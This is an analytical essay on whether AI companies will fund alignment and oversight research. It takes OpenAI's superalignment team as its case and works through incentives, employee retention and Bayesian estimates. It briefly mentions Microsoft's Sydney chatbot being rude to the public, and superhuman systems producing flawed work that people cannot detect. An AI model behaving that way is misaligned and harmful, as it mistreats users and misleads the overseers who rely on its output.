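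Habryka and Christiano agreed on more than they seemed to. Habryka observed that before ChatGPT no other laboratory focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system, apart from Anthropic, which had many of the same people. Christiano said his group was "doing it before it was a big deal commercially" and that others would have done it later, when it mattered. On both accounts, researchers who cared about safety did the early work at an organisation that had started as a nonprofit, and commercial demand came later.

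RLHF is good evidence that companies will adopt an alignment method once it improves something they sell, but much weaker evidence that they will fund such a method years in advance, as OpenAI promised to do in 2023.

### Costs now, benefits later

The forum post *Who aligns the alignment researchers* makes the pessimistic argument that alignment earns a company nothing except where it makes models more capable, so investors who want a return will fund capabilities. This is too strong for present models, since Anthropic's customers pay for reliability. The argument is more persuasive for oversight of superhuman models.

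- As long as people can still check a system's work, a method for supervising work they can't check adds little to what the company can charge.
- Competitors can copy a published method or hire the people who invented it. Anthropic did both, when its agents worked on the weak-to-strong problem under two researchers who had helped to write OpenAI's paper.
- Experiments take chips that the company could use to train or run its next product.

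A hypothetical example shows how uncertainty, shared benefits and delay together reduce what a company would spend. Suppose an oversight method would be worth $10 billion to the whole industry in five years, but there is only a 50% chance that anyone will need it by then. The method's expected value is $5 billion. If the company that develops it can keep only a fifth of the benefit, its expected gain is $1 billion. A company that wants a 20% annual return would pay at most about $400 million for that today. The research would still be worth funding, but the company would fund much less of it than the industry as a whole should want.

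Secrecy could make alignment research more worthwhile for the company. Aschenbrenner wondered whether valuable alignment techniques would become trade secrets. If they did, a developer could keep more of the benefit, but other developers' systems would be less safe. Demand would also be harder to observe, since outsiders might mistake a lack of publications for a lack of research.

Another forum post, *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk*, distinguishes alignment taxes, the extra costs of building a safer system, from alignment windfalls, methods that make a system both safer and more profitable. Under strong competition, companies see the taxes as inefficiencies to eliminate. The superalignment team produced examples of both. Its work on an AI critic led to a code reviewer that OpenAI uses every day, while its prover–verifier games made solutions easier to read but gave up about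 half of the possible gain in accuracy. It isn't surprising that only the critic work has documented use.

Governments can change these incentives by making unsafe methods more expensive, as they have done with pollution and dangerous consumer products. OpenAI made a related argument in 2026, when it proposed limits on superintelligence. It wanted shared standards so that more cautious developers would not be at a competitive disadvantage, and complained that it was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable rules. A company has little incentive to be cautious if caution loses it customers and its rivals do nothing.

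According to Time's *Inside Anthropic*, Amodei worried while at OpenAI that market incentives could help undermine safety. His later remarks about synergies do not contradict this, because customers can reward the safety they notice while competition discourages the kind they can't see.

### Will the demand arrive in time?

An optimist can accept all of this and reply that companies will start paying when they need the research. Waiting also has an advantage, because oversight methods may not work on weak models. Christiano had expected debate and related methods to start giving interesting results on one of the smaller GPT-3 models, but he later thought the models would have to be roughly a hundred times larger. He found it a compelling criticism of his early work that researchers could have waited for better models and spent the time on something else. He also expected most useful safety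 work to happen once researchers had systems much closer to being dangerous.

But research takes time even after it becomes possible. Christiano started his RLHF work at OpenAI more than five years before the company released ChatGPT. He had planned to finish a version for language models in the first half of 2018, but it took about two and a half times as long as he expected. If oversight research also takes five years, a company that needs the results in 2028 should have started in 2023.

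A critic suggested that early work on RLHF made no difference if others would have done it anyway. Christiano answered that "doing things sooner" matters a lot in most of science and engineering. The same point is the best reason not to wait for customers to demand oversight. Anthropic's experiments suggest that automated researchers could shorten the delay caused by waiting, but they have done so only on problems where people can already measure progress.

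Companies might also fail to notice when they need oversight, and demand that depends on visible failures will come late if people can't see the failures. Microsoft could see that Sydney had gone wrong because it was rude to people in public. When a superhuman system produces flawed work that nobody can tell from good work, customers may not complain, and sales may even rise.

Aschenbrenner expected society to react to AI abruptly and incompetently. He compared the abruptness to early 2020, when Americans ignored the coronavirus in February and went into lockdown a few weeks later. Such a reaction could, within days, stop a company from releasing a model, and it could bring in a great deal of money for research, but it couldn't replace several years of experiments. The company would then have to choose between a long delay and relying on whatever evidence it could gather quickly.

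### What employees wanted

Safety research can benefit an AI company commercially by helping it attract and keep researchers, as well as by meeting customer demand. AI companies compete for a small number of skilled researchers, some of whom want to work on safety. Mowshowitz quotes Leike telling *The New Yorker* that the superalignment team was "a pretty effective retention tool".

OpenAI had depended on this motive from the start. Altman told early recruits that it would remain a pure nonprofit, and programmers took significant pay cuts to work there. For people like them, a serious safety programme was part of the job's appeal, and OpenAI could expand that programme instead of offering a higher salary.

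Leike's remark suggests one reason why OpenAI made such a large promise and then did so little to prepare to keep it. The announcement could persuade researchers to stay before OpenAI had delivered any of the promised compute. Suppose the promise kept 30 researchers at OpenAI for four years, and each was worth $5 million a year to the company. The benefit would be $600 million, but the promised compute was potentially worth a billion dollars or more. On those invented figures, a company interested only in retention would profit from the promise only if it didn't keep it.

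Leike's remark does not establish that retention was the motive. He was describing the team's effect, long after he had left in frustration. A sincere promise would have kept people at the company just as well. OpenAI's leaders may have believed in the research in July 2023 and decided it needed too many chips once they were in short supply. Either way, the remark is evidence of some demand, since OpenAI had employees who cared enough about this work that promising it was useful.

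Employees can sometimes get what they want by threatening to leave. Years earlier, OpenAI executives had discussed a "countries plan" in which governments would compete to fund the company for fear of what would happen if they didn't. The executives dropped the plan after several employees talked about quitting. A former colleague named Hedley told *The New Yorker* that the risk of losing staff always mattered more to Altman than the risk of causing a war between great powers. Brockman says he was not serious about the idea. Employees also threatened to quit over Altman's firing, and he was reinstated.

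The superalignment researchers had much less leverage. There were few of them, and they resigned one at a time, so OpenAI never faced losing the whole team at once. The shortage built up over a series of quarterly budgets, so there was no single day on which the company clearly broke its word. The pledge was too vague for the researchers to prove that the company owed more, and the exit terms discouraged public complaints.

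Each resignation also left fewer people at OpenAI to insist that it keep its promise. Employee demand for safety research can therefore fade at a company that disappoints its safety researchers. That demand can persist elsewhere in the industry, since Leike, Kirchner and Schulman all went to Anthropic. Pressure from employees may affect which company does the research more than how much of it gets done.

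### How far to change one's mind

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much the team's end should change anyone's opinion:

new odds = old odds × P(collapse if demand is absent) / P(collapse if demand is present)

As an example with invented probabilities, suppose a team like this one has a 0.8 chance of collapsing within a year if there is no commercial demand for its work, and 0.4 if there is. Because the collapse is twice as likely without demand, someone who started at even odds should move to 2 to 1, or a 67% probability that demand is absent.

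The fight over Altman weakens the inference from the team's end to a lack of demand, because it could have ended the team whatever OpenAI thought of the research. Suppose that, without the fight, the team had an 80% chance of collapsing if there was no demand and a 40% chance if there was. If the fight alone had a 50% chance of destroying the team, it would halve the team's chance of survival in both cases, raising the chances of collapse to 90% and 70%. Starting from even odds, the team's end would then favor a lack of demand by only 9 to 7, rather than 2 to 1.

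| Chance that the conflict alone ends the team | P(collapse), demand absent | P(collapse), demand present | Odds that demand is absent, starting from even | Probability that demand is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 50% | 0.9 | 0.7 | 9 to 7 | 56% |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% |

An update this small won't settle many arguments. With the figures in the middle row, someone who was 20% confident that demand was absent would move to 24%, and someone who was 80% confident would move to 84%.

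People also hear more about teams that fail than about teams that carry on. Suppose three companies each had such a team, and the teams' fates were independent. Using the first row's figures, the chance that at least one would collapse is 99% without demand and 78% with it, so someone looking for a failure would probably find one either way. Learning only that at least one team had collapsed would move even odds to about 1.3 to 1 in favor of no demand.

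The survival of Leike's team at Anthropic should count as evidence too. But Anthropic's founders cared so much about safety that they might keep such a team without much commercial reason. If the team's chance of surviving was 0.8 without commercial demand and 0.9 with it, its survival would lower the odds against demand from 9:7 to 8:7. A similar team's survival at a company with no special commitment to safety would be stronger evidence.

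The shortage of chips could be better evidence than the collapse if it began before the board crisis in November, because the crisis could not explain earlier refusals. But Kahn's sources disagreed about when the shortage began, and most of them described a decline after November.

### What a single case leaves mixed together

In 2023, OpenAI had a very popular new product and was short of chips. Its refusal to give the team more chips may show how a company behaves in that position, but not how it would treat the same research if it had capacity to spare. Google, which designs its own AI chips and makes large profits from other businesses, might choose differently, as might OpenAI in a slower year.

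OpenAI also had no comparable team whose leader stayed out of the dispute with Altman. AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment were the closest, but neither did research on oversight, so OpenAI could have closed them for reasons unrelated to the value of that research.

Researchers who felt badly treated had more reason to talk to reporters, so the anonymous accounts may be one-sided. The accounts are credible about how little compute the team received but less reliable about why, since most of the sources probably did not take part in the decisions. The executives who took part have mostly not explained the decisions.

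A company can want some oversight research without wanting a billion dollars' worth. OpenAI paid the team's researchers and gave them some computing power, though far less than they expected. The episode is therefore better evidence against demand on the scale of the pledge than against any demand at all.

Finally, the team's breakup is evidence about funding for the research but only weak evidence about its use. OpenAI later built a code reviewer from the same line of research.
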